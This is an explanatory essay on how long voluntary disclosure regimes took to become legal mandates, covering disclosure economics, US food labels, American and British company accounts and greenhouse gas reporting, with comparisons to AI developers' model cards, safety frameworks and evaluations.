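# How long voluntary disclosure takes to become mandatory, and what that implies for AI

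## What is a voluntary disclosure regime, and when does it count as mandatory?

Disclosure rules require firms to give information to the public or an authority, but otherwise leave them free to run their business as they choose. For example, a food maker may have to print the fat content on the packet, but the rule doesn't limit how much fat the food can contain. Governments use such rules for company accounts, pollution, medicines, personal data and many other subjects. In many of these fields, some firms published the information before any law required it, often in a format designed by an industry body, campaign group or government agency.

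AI disclosure is partway through the same process. In 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, chose for themselves most of what they published about the risks of those models. California and the European Union have since made some of these disclosures mandatory, while others remain voluntary. When AI disclosure becomes mandatory therefore depends on the item and the jurisdiction, because a document that is legally required in one place may be voluntary in another.

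### Voluntary, private and legal duties

A voluntary disclosure regime is an organised scheme, standard or standing request under which firms publish or report information that no law requires of them. A template that an agency issues and many firms fill in counts as a regime, but one firm putting a safety report on its website does not. A mandate is a legal duty to disclose, backed by a penalty or another legal remedy. Conversion occurs when the same jurisdiction enacts a mandate that covers substantially what the voluntary regime covered, for the same kind of firm.

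Two arrangements fall between these. A private mandate is a duty imposed by a non-state body, and the usual example is a stock exchange's listing rule. A company that refuses to publish accounts may lose its listing, which could hurt more than a fine, but it breaks no law and can avoid the duty by not listing. A comply-or-explain rule requires a firm either to make a given disclosure or to state why it has not. Even where such a rule has legal force, the disclosure itself remains optional, because a paragraph of explanation satisfies the rule. Neither arrangement counts as conversion here. This is a choice, and it makes some voluntary phases look longer than they would if listing rules were treated as equivalent to statutes.

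The audience for a disclosure matters too. Public disclosure works because customers, investors, insurers and journalists can act on what they learn. A report to a regulator may stay confidential permanently, and its value depends on what the regulator can do with it. A legislature can require either without the other. If firms have been publishing test results voluntarily, a new law that makes them notify a ministry of accidents does not make publishing those results mandatory, even if newspapers describe the law as mandatory transparency.

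### The AI disclosures at issue

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its uses, limits and test results; developers call the longer version a system card. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Capability evaluations are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or attack computer systems. An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or escaped its developer's control. In an independent audit, an outside party with no stake in the result checks whether the developer's claims are true and whether the developer follows its framework.

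These items require different work from a firm. A developer can simply write a framework, but it can publish an evaluation result only if someone has run the evaluation, and an audit requires giving outsiders access. To cover developers that do not test, a law on evaluations would have to require testing as well as publication.

### Why firms disclose unasked

The everyday explanation for voluntary disclosure is competition. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff observe in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that competition drives food manufacturers to label the desirable attributes of their products voluntarily, and to hire third-party certifiers so that buyers believe the labels. Economic theory has a much stronger version, the unravelling argument, in which even firms with bad news end up revealing it. The classic statements are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure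 about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981.

Suppose three firms sell a product whose quality buyers cannot see before they pay. If buyers knew the quality, they would pay 90 for firm A's product, 40 for firm B's and 20 for firm C's. Each firm knows its own product's quality, and buyers know this. Each firm can prove its quality at no cost but cannot lie about it.

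1. If all three firms stay silent, buyers cannot tell them apart and offer the average, 50. Firm A would get 90 by disclosing, so it discloses.
2. Buyers now know that a silent firm must be B or C, and they offer the average of those two, 30. Firm B would get 40 by disclosing, so it discloses.
3. Only firm C is still silent. Buyers work out that its product is worth 20 and offer 20, whether or not C says anything.

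No law has compelled anyone, and buyers know everything.

Grossman's more surprising claim is that full disclosure does not require competition between sellers. Suppose a single seller offers boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. If a label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have gained by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but may not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

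Grossman distinguished laws that require disclosure from laws against lying, and asked what disclosure laws add. Where unravelling works fully, a ban on false statements is enough, and making disclosure mandatory adds nothing. The case for mandates, at least as a way of informing buyers, therefore depends on how unravelling fails.

### Where unravelling stops

The result depends on two assumptions, according to lecture notes from Duke University (2025): that the manager always has the information and the market knows it, and that disclosure costs nothing. Soon after the result appeared, each assumption was the subject of a well-known paper.

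In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analyzed what happens when disclosure is costly. The cost may be the expense of preparing the information, or the business a firm loses when rivals read it. If disclosure costs 25 in the example above, Firm A still discloses, because it keeps 65 of its 90, more than the 50 it would get if every firm stayed silent. Firm B would keep only 15 of its 40, less than the 20 it would get even if buyers took it for the worst firm in the market. So B and C both stay silent, and buyers offer each of them 30.

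Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has anything to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, and three firms that have never tested their products join the market. They do not know their own quality, and a buyer's best guess for each is the average, 50. Buyers know that three of the six firms have test results, but not which three. Firm A discloses its 90 as before. The five silent firms are then worth, on average, (50 + 50 + 50 + 40 + 20) ÷ 5 = 42. Firm B gets 42 by staying silent and 40 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish it from a firm that never tested.

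Dye's case seems to fit capability evaluations closely. If a developer publishes no result on, for example, whether its model can help with biological weapons, readers cannot easily tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

Other conditions can fail just as easily. Grossman's firms make statements that anyone can check cheaply afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not qualify, because nobody can say exactly what would make it true. A bare statement that an AI model is safe seems to have much the same problem. For qualities that are too costly to verify, Grossman's firms can instead offer a warranty against some visible failure, such as a car breaking down. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports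 the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and is not fooled, but does not learn everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds the case of a firm that is unsure what its audience wants to hear.

American food labels are a good test of how far unravelling goes in practice, because until the 1990s the makers of most packaged foods could choose whether to print nutrition information. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after labels became compulsory. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one but most higher-fat dressings did not, so unravelling was only partial. Sales of high-fat dressings fell significantly once labels became compulsory. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, as the theory requires,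 the new labels should not have put them off, so it appears that many had not been suspicious enough.

The wider market looked similar. *Nutrition Labeling*, a 1990 National Academies committee report, found that after 17 years of the voluntary system, over half of packaged foods carried some nutrition labelling and at least 40 percent carried none. The first figure overstates voluntary disclosure because the rules already required a label on some of those foods.

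### Which date counts

The measured length of a voluntary phase depends on which dates mark its start and end, and there are several candidates for each. Four dates are worth tracking in every case: the start of the scheme; enactment, when a legislature or agency adopts the duty; application, when firms must first comply; and first enforcement, when an authority first acts against a firm under the rule. A spell runs from the start of the scheme to enactment, or to the present if no mandate has come. Enactment is a convenient end point because it is usually easy to date and marks the political decision. A compliance officer would care more about application, and someone who doubts that rules matter until they are enforced would care more about first enforcement.

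Nutrition labelling shows how much depends on this. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Front-of-Package Nutrition Rating Systems and Symbols* (2010), a White House conference in 1969 recommended that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food labels, consider a system for identifying the nutritional qualities of food. The agency proposed rules in 1972 and completed them in 1973. They prescribed a standard label format, which was voluntary unless a food had added nutrients or its maker made a nutrition claim for it. At hearings in 1978 the vast majority of comments favoured a general mandate, but few regulatory changes followed. In July 1990 the FDA proposed compulsory labels for almost all packaged foods, though it acknowledged some doubt about its legal power to require them. Congress resolved that doubt in November by passing the Nutrition Labeling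 and Education Act, and the agency published final rules in January 1993. The FDA's *Important NLEA Dates* lists when the various requirements took effect.

| Event taken as the end of the voluntary phase | Date | Years after the 1973 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Labels compulsory on foods with added nutrients or nutrition claims | 1973 | 0 |
| Congress passes the Act (enactment) | 8 November 1990 | 17 |
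| FDA publishes final rules | 6 January 1993 | 20 |
| Most packaged foods must comply (application) | 8 May 1994 | 21 |
| Dietary supplements must comply | 1 July 1995 | 22 |

The period from start to enactment is 17 years, from 1973 to 1990. Counting from the 1969 conference would make it 21, but firms could not yet join a scheme that had only been recommended to an agency. The entry of zero is a bigger problem. Under these rules, nutrition labelling was never voluntary for a cereal maker that wanted to advertise added vitamins, so "voluntary from 1973 to 1990" is true only for makers that added no nutrients and made no nutrition claims.

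Even the application date moved. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 103-261* (1994) was approved on 26 May 1994, 18 days after the original deadline. It gave firms until 8 August to use up labels printed before that deadline, provided they certified by mid-June that they would comply afterwards.

The date of first enforcement is harder to establish, partly because it depends on how an agency works. In the system the National Academies committee described in 1990, the Department of Agriculture had to approve every meat and poultry label in advance, so in theory no product under its authority broke the rules. The FDA had no such power. A manufacturer could print a new label and risk a later challenge, so compliance depended on how closely the agency watched. In March 2010, almost 16 years after the duty began to apply, the Los Angeles Times' *FDA issues warnings on food labels* reported warning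 letters to 17 producers, which a consumer group welcomed as "a once in a generation event". The group's reaction suggests that crackdowns on this scale had been rare, but the letters concerned misleading claims rather than missing labels, so they do not date the first enforcement of the labelling duty.

The Act did not make all nutrition labelling mandatory at once. It set up a voluntary programme for raw fruit, vegetables and fish, and the 1993 rules exempted restaurant food. The FDA added trans fat to the compulsory list under the same statute in 2003, after new evidence that it raises harmful cholesterol. That was 13 years after the mandate for calories.

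## How long did company financial disclosure take to become mandatory?

Company accounts stayed voluntary for much longer than food labels did. In the United States, about 68 years passed between the New York Stock Exchange's first requests for accounts and the federal law that made listed companies file them. Many companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges were exempt for another 30 years. In 1844 the British Parliament required companies to file a balance sheet, but it abolished the requirement 12 years later and did not restore it until 1907.

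### The New York Stock Exchange asks for accounts

By 1865, a company that wanted a place on the exchange's main list had to apply with "a full statement of capital, number of shares, resources, &c.", according to Financial History (2016). The company gave this statement once, on admission, and did not promise any more. Accounting historians usually date the first request for continuing accounts to 1866. In the best-known reply, the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad said that it published no statements and had not done so for years.

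Manufacturers were often just as secretive. Many of their officers argued that publishing revenues and profit margins would help competitors, and some complained of the expense. These are the two deterrents that stop unravelling in Verrecchia's model. From 1885 to 1910 the exchange also ran an "unlisted department", where shares could trade even if the company had supplied no accounts.

The exchange was slow to turn its requests into contractual obligations. From about 1900 it made new applicants promise, in their listing agreements, to publish a balance sheet and an income statement every year. By 1914 its governing committee could suspend dealings in a company's shares or remove them from the exchange, according to Financial History. *The work of the Stock Exchange*, a book from the interwar years, reports that the exchange required quarterly earnings statements unless an applicant could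 show good reason for leniency. In 1933 the exchange told new applicants that they would need an independent audit. The American Institute of Accountants' *Correspondence between the Special Committee on Co-operation with Stock Exchanges* (1934) records the earlier discussions between the exchange and the accounting profession.

All of these were private mandates, and because the promises came with new applications, companies already on the list could hold out for longer.

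In 1911 Kansas passed the first comprehensive state securities law, which required companies selling securities there to get a permit from the state's bank commissioner and file information about their finances. Almost every other state had a similar law by 1933. But these "blue sky" laws mainly regulated the sale of new securities, and many of them exempted anything listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so they did not make the exchange's voluntary disclosure regime mandatory.

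Federal law made financial disclosure mandatory after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act, signed on 27 May 1933, covered companies offering new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act, signed on 6 June 1934, covered companies whose existing shares traded on an exchange and required them to keep reporting while they remained listed. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could prescribe the contents of the reports and has since written rules on climate risk and cyber incidents.

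### What the 1934 Act added

Most listed companies already published much of what the Act required. The accounting scholar George Benston found in a 1973 study of companies on the New York exchange that, just before the Act, all of them published balance sheets, 62 percent disclosed their sales, and 94 percent had their accounts audited by certified public accountants, up from 82 percent in 1926.

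The share of companies that disclosed sales is the best guide to what companies did voluntarily. Listing agreements called for balance sheets, but the exchange evidently did not insist on sales figures, and 38 percent of companies kept them private. Voluntary nutrition labelling left a similar gap.

Benston then used the Act as a test, because it forced the 38 percent to start disclosing sales while the other companies carried on as before. If investors had been missing something important, the share prices of the newly disclosing companies should have moved differently from the others' once the figures came out. Benston found no measurable effect and concluded that the requirement had been of little value to investors.

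Benston's test is narrower than that conclusion. The companies that had not published their sales already published their balance sheets and profits, so he was mostly measuring the value of adding sales figures. Both groups also came under the Act's penalties for false statements. If those penalties made every company's accounts more reliable, a comparison between the two groups would not show that benefit.

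In *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, Binz and Graham tried to avoid this problem by looking at short periods around earnings announcements. They found that announcements carried more information for investors after the Act, and that the increase was larger for the treatment group than for the comparison group. This suggests that a mandate can matter even where nearly everyone already publishes, perhaps because investors trust the figures more.

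There is a similar dispute about the 1933 Act. The economist George Stigler dismissed the case that earlier disclosure had been inadequate as a "promiscuous collection of conventional beliefs and personal prejudices". *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System* quotes this remark, then defends the mandate with evidence from old prospectuses. The two sides disagree about the quality and usefulness of what companies published, but both can accept that companies disclosed a good deal voluntarily.

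### Thirty more years for over-the-counter companies

Shares that did not trade on an exchange changed hands "over the counter", through dealers who quoted prices to one another. The 1934 Act left the companies behind these shares almost untouched. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, set out the four duties that listed companies had to meet:

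- register with the SEC, giving detailed financial information;
- file regular financial reports;
- send shareholders informative statements before they voted;
- report the shareholdings and trades of insiders.

A 1936 law extended the registration and regular reporting requirements to over-the-counter companies that made substantial new public offerings. Other over-the-counter companies had none of the four duties, however large they were.

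Some companies disclosed their finances without being required to. In a random sample of over-the-counter companies that the SEC examined in 1962, nearly three quarters had issued some report on their finances that year, although the law already required some of them to. Disclosure about management was much worse. Of the requests for shareholders' votes in director elections, 95 percent left out managers' pay.

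Many of these companies could probably have listed. Greenstone and colleagues found the market value of 1,033 of them at the start of 1963, and 532 were worth more than the bottom quarter of companies on the New York and American exchanges. Observers at the time widely believed that such companies stayed unlisted to avoid the disclosure rules.

Proposals to close the gap failed repeatedly. Senator Frear of Delaware introduced a bill in 1949, but Congress turned to other priorities, including the Korean War. In 1961 the SEC's new chairman, William Cary, also called for action, without success. In April 1963 the SEC published the first part of its *Special Study* of the securities markets, which Congress had commissioned, and the Senate passed a bill within four months. The House took another year, mainly to settle the size thresholds and whether to exempt banks and insurers. President Johnson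 signed the amendments on 20 August 1964.

The new law gave Greenstone and colleagues an unusually good natural experiment because it greatly increased some companies' duties and left others' unchanged. They collected weekly share prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies from issues of the newspaper *Barron's* and sorted the companies by size and by whether they already filed reports with the SEC. The most affected group went from having none of the four duties to having all of them. The main comparison group was listed companies of similar size and valuation, which had been subject to all four since the 1930s.

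1. Between January 1963 and November 1965, as the law was proposed, passed and applied, shares in the most affected group returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than expected, relative to the listed companies and after adjustment for market-wide factors.
2. In the weeks around the news that a particular company had begun to comply, its shares rose by about 3.5 percent more than expected. These weeks differed from company to company, so a single event in the wider market cannot easily explain the rise.
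3. From November 1965 to the end of 1966, when almost no news about the law emerged, the researchers found no significant difference. This was a check that over-the-counter shares were not simply doing better in general.

The 3.5 percent gain is more reliable than the larger one, which depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw data, the larger gain's difference from listed companies is not significant. Higher share prices also do not prove that the law made society richer, since shareholders may have gained only what managers lost. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that companies were already disclosing everything investors would pay for.

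They also point out that the unravelling argument assumes the one who decides to disclose good news also benefits from it. In a large company, managers decide what to publish but shareholders get most of the benefit, so a manager with generous perks or profitable inside trades may prefer not to disclose even when disclosure would raise the share price.

The benefit may not extend to very small companies. Greenstone and colleagues cite Bushee and Leuz, who studied the extension of similar requirements in 1999 to small companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic quotation service. A large fraction left the service instead of complying, and the decision to leave was associated with a 6 to 25 percent fall in market value. Those companies were worth about $9 million on average, compared with about $280 million for the most affected companies in 1964.

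### Britain repeals its mandate

Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let businesses incorporate by registering with a government registrar, without a royal charter or their own Act of Parliament. In return, they had to draw up a "full and fair" balance sheet every year, have it audited, send it to shareholders and file it with the registrar. A select committee under William Gladstone had investigated fraudulent companies and hoped that regular accounts would expose mismanagement.

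The duty worked badly. Napier (2010), in *The History of Financial Reporting in the United Kingdom*, writes that filing was weakly enforced and that even contemporary critics thought the balance sheets meaningless, because the Act did not specify their contents. Auditors had to be shareholders but needed no knowledge of accounting, and they tended to be close to the directors.

Parliament chose to repeal the rules rather than repair these faults because the government's priorities had changed. *Development of the statutory financial audit* records that Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced the 1856 bill, did not want to put "the slightest obstacle" in the way of new limited companies. Parliament had granted limited liability only a year earlier, and some commentators had argued that companies should publish their accounts in return.

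The 1856 Act made the accounting rules fully voluntary by moving them into model articles, a ready-made constitution that a company could adopt, amend or ignore. The model articles included a standard format designed by the state, and were in some ways stricter than the old law. For example, they included an income and expenditure account, and under them auditors had to tell shareholders directly whether the balance sheet was full and fair.

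How many companies followed the model articles is uncertain. Napier says companies adopted them widely, perhaps with changes, whereas *Development of the statutory financial audit* says the audit provisions did not apply to "many, perhaps most, companies". Both could be right if companies often adopted the articles but struck out parts of them. The London Stock Exchange added some pressure by requiring companies traded there to deposit their annual balance sheets.

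The repeal also did not apply to railways, canals and other companies with their own Acts of Parliament. The UK Parliament's *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* still required them to produce a balance sheet and a statement of profit or loss. These companies made up most of the capital on British exchanges until late in the century, so the voluntary phase applied mainly to newer and smaller businesses.

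### The duty returns in stages

Scandal alone did not bring the mandate back quickly. The bank Overend, Gurney collapsed in 1866, and the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878 after hiding massive losses with false accounts, yet registered companies in general had no such duty until 1900. By then there were about 30,000 companies, a court decision of 1897 had confirmed that almost any business could become one, and an established accountancy profession could do the audits. The Companies Act 1900, which aimed to prevent fraud in the formation and management of companies, again required an annual audited balance sheet for shareholders.

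The public had to wait for company balance sheets until the UK's *Companies Act 1907*, which received royal assent on 28 August of that year. It required public companies to file a balance sheet with the registrar but exempted private companies, a new category with no more than 50 members. Parliament re-enacted the requirement in 1908, and that version survives in the Irish Statute Book as *Annual list of members and summary*. Under it, the balance sheet did not have to include profit or loss, and a company that failed to comply could be fined up to £5 a day.

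Enforcement was light. According to Hansard (1913), the official record of Parliament, the registrar wrote to companies regarding 34,667 defaults between 1908 and 1912, while the government issued 208 summonses, or about one for every 167 defaults. These figures cover all the returns that companies had to file, so the numbers for balance sheets alone were smaller. Summonses usually succeeded. In 1910, 61 summonses led to 59 convictions (Hansard, 1913).

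Companies could also comply without revealing much. A public company could file a different balance sheet from the one it showed shareholders, or hold its businesses through private subsidiaries that filed nothing. In 1914 the soap maker Lever Brothers reported assets of about £16 million, of which about £10 million was investments in subsidiaries and associated companies.

Parliament closed these gaps slowly. An Act of 1928, which became part of the Companies Act 1929, made companies file the balance sheet that shareholders had approved, and it specified some basic items the balance sheet had to include. Shareholders also became entitled to a profit and loss account, but nobody had to audit or file it. The main institute of accountants had resisted, saying more detail would "do more harm than good".

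The Royal Mail Steam Packet Company case soon showed how much the 1929 rules still allowed. In 1926 the company made an operating loss of over £500,000 but reported a profit of nearly £500,000 by drawing on hidden reserves and undisclosed dividends from subsidiaries. At the trial in 1931, a leading accountant testified that such methods were common among large companies, and the court acquitted the chairman and the auditor of publishing false accounts. Napier explains that reform did not follow immediately because the case came too soon after the last Act, and the slump then absorbed the government's attention. Parliament required an audited profit and loss account and group accounts in 1947, and consolidated the rules in the Companies Act 1948.

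### The dates for the three spells

| Companies | Start | Enactment | Application | First enforcement | Years from start to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, on the New York exchange | 1866 | 6 June 1934 | 1 October 1934; full registration by July 1935 | Not established | 68 |
| US, over the counter | 1934 | 20 August 1964 | Financial years ending after 1 July 1964, or after 1 July 1966 for companies with 500 to 750 shareholders | Not established; first filings in autumn 1964 | 30 |
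| UK, registered public companies | 14 July 1856 | 28 August 1907 | 1 July 1908 | Probably 1908 or soon after | 51 |

The start date for the New York exchange is the most debatable, because a request that companies could ignore is a weak disclosure regime. Counting from the listing agreements of about 1900 would shorten the period to 34 years.

Federal law began to treat over-the-counter companies differently from listed ones in 1934. There was no organised scheme for requesting accounts from over-the-counter companies, so strictly speaking this was a 30-year exemption, and the case belongs in the sample only with that warning.

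Britain's voluntary period clearly began in 1856, when that year's Act introduced the model articles, but its end date is debatable. The table uses 1907 because the law Parliament repealed had required a balance sheet that outsiders could read. If a mandatory balance sheet for shareholders is enough, the period ended in 1900, after 44 years. If an audited profit and loss account must also be mandatory, it ended in 1947, after 91 years.

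## How long did greenhouse gas reporting take to become mandatory?

Greenhouse gas reporting became mandatory much faster than company accounts did. Reporting by industrial facilities in the United States and listed companies in Britain went from a voluntary scheme to a legal duty in 12 years or less. But the SEC, which adopted a rule on climate disclosure to American investors in 2024, suspended it within a month and now proposes to repeal it.

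Some of these schemes collect emissions figures, while others cover climate risk, such as how floods, drought or a carbon tax might hurt the business. Emissions figures come in three "scopes". For an airline, Scope 1 covers emissions from sources it owns or controls, chiefly from burning jet fuel. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions from its suppliers and customers, such as those from building its aircraft. The terms come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary accounting standard that an environmental think tank and a business group first published in 2001.

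### American facilities

Section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the federal government to set up a register where companies could report their emissions voluntarily. The Department of Energy issued guidelines in 1994, and the first reports arrived in 1995. Companies could largely choose what to include, so they could report a single project that had cut emissions and leave out their total.

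Congress ended the voluntary phase through an appropriations act of December 2007, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) money to write a rule requiring emissions reports from large sources across the economy and set a deadline for the rule. The agency completed it in September 2009. The rule mostly covered facilities that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year. They had to track their emissions from 1 January 2010 and filed their first reports in 2011.

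Enactment could be dated to the 2007 act or to the EPA's rule two years later. The act did not itself require any factory to report, but it required the EPA to write a rule that would, so 2007 seems the better date for the political decision. That makes the voluntary phase 12 years long, or 14 if it ended with the rule. Large power plants are an exception because the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 already required them to report carbon dioxide emissions.

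California moved faster. State laws of 2000 and 2001 created the California Climate Action Registry, a non-profit that began work in about 2002. Members reported their total emissions in the state and had an outside party check the figures. In return, the state promised to try to get them credit for early reductions under any future regulation, so some members probably joined because they expected a mandate.

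In September 2006, after about four years of voluntary reporting, the state's main climate law, AB 32, ordered the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to require emissions reports. CARB adopted its rule in December 2007, and facilities first reported in 2009, on their 2008 emissions. The two schemes don't match exactly, because the registry signed up whole organisations, including cities and universities, while the mandate applied to large facilities.

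### Listed companies in Britain

The Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), a London non-profit, writes to companies on behalf of large investors and asks them to complete a questionnaire on emissions and climate risk. It sent its first request in about 2002, to some of the world's largest listed companies. Like the New York Stock Exchange's requests in the 1860s, it had no legal force, but it came from shareholders. Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* reports that more than 500 institutional investors later backed the survey, and traces how the British government came to make reporting mandatory.

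The Climate Change Act 2008 required ministers to make emissions reporting compulsory by April 2012 or explain to Parliament why they had not. In 2011 ministers consulted on four options, three of them mandatory. In March 2012 they chose to explain. Their main reason was that compulsory reporting might burden business unnecessarily. On 20 June, the Deputy Prime Minister announced that reporting would be compulsory after all.

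Parliament had received the regulations by August 2013. They required UK-incorporated listed companies to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in annual reports for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. Companies also had to give a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. The voluntary phase therefore lasted about 11 years, though it was shorter for smaller listed companies, which CDP did not approach at first. This count ends in 2013 rather than with the 2008 Act, which would give six years, because that Act still let ministers decide against a mandate.

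Climate-risk reporting took less than half as long. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published its recommendations in June 2017. Unlike CDP's questionnaire, they had official backing from the start. The TCFD's members came from business and finance, but it was set up by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators.

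Britain's financial regulator added the recommendations to its listing rules in 2021 on a comply-or-explain basis, so that step does not count as conversion. Regulations made in January 2022, about four and a half years after the recommendations, created a statutory duty for the largest companies, including some private ones, for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2022. Directors may still omit some items, such as targets, if they reasonably believe that readers do not need them to understand the business and they explain why.

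### How voluntary standards became legal text

The new laws took much of their content from the voluntary schemes. AB 32 required CARB to use the registry's methods where feasible, and exempted companies that had joined by the end of 2006 from significant changes to their reporting. The British regulations of 2013 used the first two scopes of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

California did the same in 2023, when it passed two laws for large companies doing business in the state. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report all three scopes, following the Protocol. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a climate-risk report every two years. The TCFD has since disbanded, and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) has absorbed the TCFD's recommendations into its own reporting standards for investors. Companies can use either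 the TCFD recommendations or the ISSB standards to comply with SB 261. *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy* (Dewey, 2026) reports that nearly all of the early filings used the TCFD recommendations.

Borrowing a standard like this saves legislators from settling technical definitions, and companies that already follow it have less to change. But a legislature can choose to adopt only part of the standard. Britain's 2013 regulations left out Scope 3, so they required only some of the information that a listed company answering CDP's whole questionnaire was already reporting.

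### What the mandate changed for firms that already reported

Many companies were already reporting before these laws required it. Grewal notes that about two-thirds of the firms under an earlier European Union mandate had already published social and environmental information voluntarily. Binz and Graham's work on earnings announcements suggested that a mandate can matter even for firms that already publish their accounts. Grewal used the British rule of 2013 to test whether the same was true of emissions reporting.

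The study compared UK-incorporated companies that had voluntarily disclosed emissions before the rule with voluntary disclosers outside the UK that faced no such rule. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule took effect. Afterward, the UK companies' emissions fell by 11.8 percent relative to those of the foreign companies, and their emissions per unit of revenue by 11.7 percent.

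Grewal's main explanation is that these companies learned from the mandatory reports how their emissions compared with their rivals'. A company might have ranked well among the voluntary reporters, then badly once everyone had to report. Companies whose ranking worsened later made larger cuts, especially if they saw emissions as a risk to their reputation. Companies in high-emitting industries also cut more, perhaps because they took the rule as a sign that a carbon tax or similar measure would follow.

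Something else that happened in Britain at the same time could explain the result, and several British and European carbon policies already applied to some of these companies. Grewal excluded companies that other events might have affected, and ran a second comparison with private British companies, which the rule did not cover. The results were similar, which makes a nationwide policy an unlikely explanation, though private companies differ from listed ones in other ways.

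Voluntary data may also be unreliable. Rouen, Cohen and a colleague found that 74 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, revised their emissions data at least once between 2010 and 2020, usually raising the earlier totals. If British companies had also been understating their emissions, and the mandate made them count more carefully, that would have raised reported emissions and made Grewal's estimate too small.

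Grewal describes two related studies that also found reductions in emissions. Downar and colleagues (2021) studied British companies that already had to report their emissions under the European Union's carbon market and then had to include the figures in their financial reports. Tomar (2023) studied American facilities that first disclosed their emissions under the EPA rule. Those facilities seem to have learned from one another's figures where they could save energy, while the British companies in Grewal's own study appear to have been more concerned with how they compared with other companies.

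### The SEC's rule and the EPA's programme

CDP's early requests went to American companies too, so voluntary disclosure to investors began at about the same time in both countries. In 2010 the SEC said in guidance that companies' existing duty to report material risks could extend to climate change. It created no new duty and did not ask for emissions figures.

The SEC proposed a specific climate rule in March 2022. One objection came from a federal office that represents small businesses, which had urged it to reconsider the breadth of its Scope 3 requirements, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. The final rule dropped Scope 3 and limited emissions reporting to a subset of large companies. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the later history:

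- 6 March 2024: the commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two.
- 4 April 2024: facing lawsuits in several federal courts, the SEC suspended the rule until the courts had ruled.
- 27 March 2025: after a change of administration, the commissioners voted to stop defending it.
- 12 September 2025: the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again.
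- 29 May 2026: the SEC proposed to repeal the whole rule, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of its legal authority.

Comments on the repeal closed on 3 August 2026, and no final decision appears to have followed by early December.

The voluntary phase in this case is better treated as still running after 24 years, because the agency suspended the rule before it applied and no company ever had to comply. Statisticians call this a censored spell, meaning one whose minimum length is known but whose end has not arrived. If the phase ended at enactment, as it normally does, it would have lasted 22 years, from 2002 to 2024. Counting from the 2010 guidance would make it 16 years so far.

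The EPA's programme has been in force since 2010, but it is not secure either. In 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to repeal it, and in mid-August 2026 the agency's overhaul was still pending. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that many oil and gas companies publicly asked the agency to keep the programme. At the same time they lobbied against a stricter method of counting methane, which one industry consultant thought could multiply some companies' reported emissions by four to ten. Companies that have paid to set up a reporting system may prefer to keep it, as long as it does not make them look worse.

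### Europe narrows its directive

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which took effect in 2023, is much broader than the American rules. Companies must report how they affect people and the environment as well as the risks they face, and they must include all three scopes of emissions where these are material.

In April 2025 the EU postponed the deadlines for companies that had not yet begun reporting. In February 2026, as Dewey describes, it cut the number of companies covered, and the duty now applies only to those with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in net turnover. For companies no longer covered, reporting has become voluntary again, much as it did for British companies in 1856.

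### California's laws in court

Governor Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 on 7 October 2023. The appeals court later estimated that they covered about 1,971 and 2,675 companies respectively (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Opponents said the laws would impose massive costs on business (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). In 2024 the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing among other things that the laws violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak.

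In August 2025, a district court declined to block either law. On 18 November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended SB 261 while it considered the case, but left SB 253 in force. The business groups then withdrew a request for the Supreme Court to intervene, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025).

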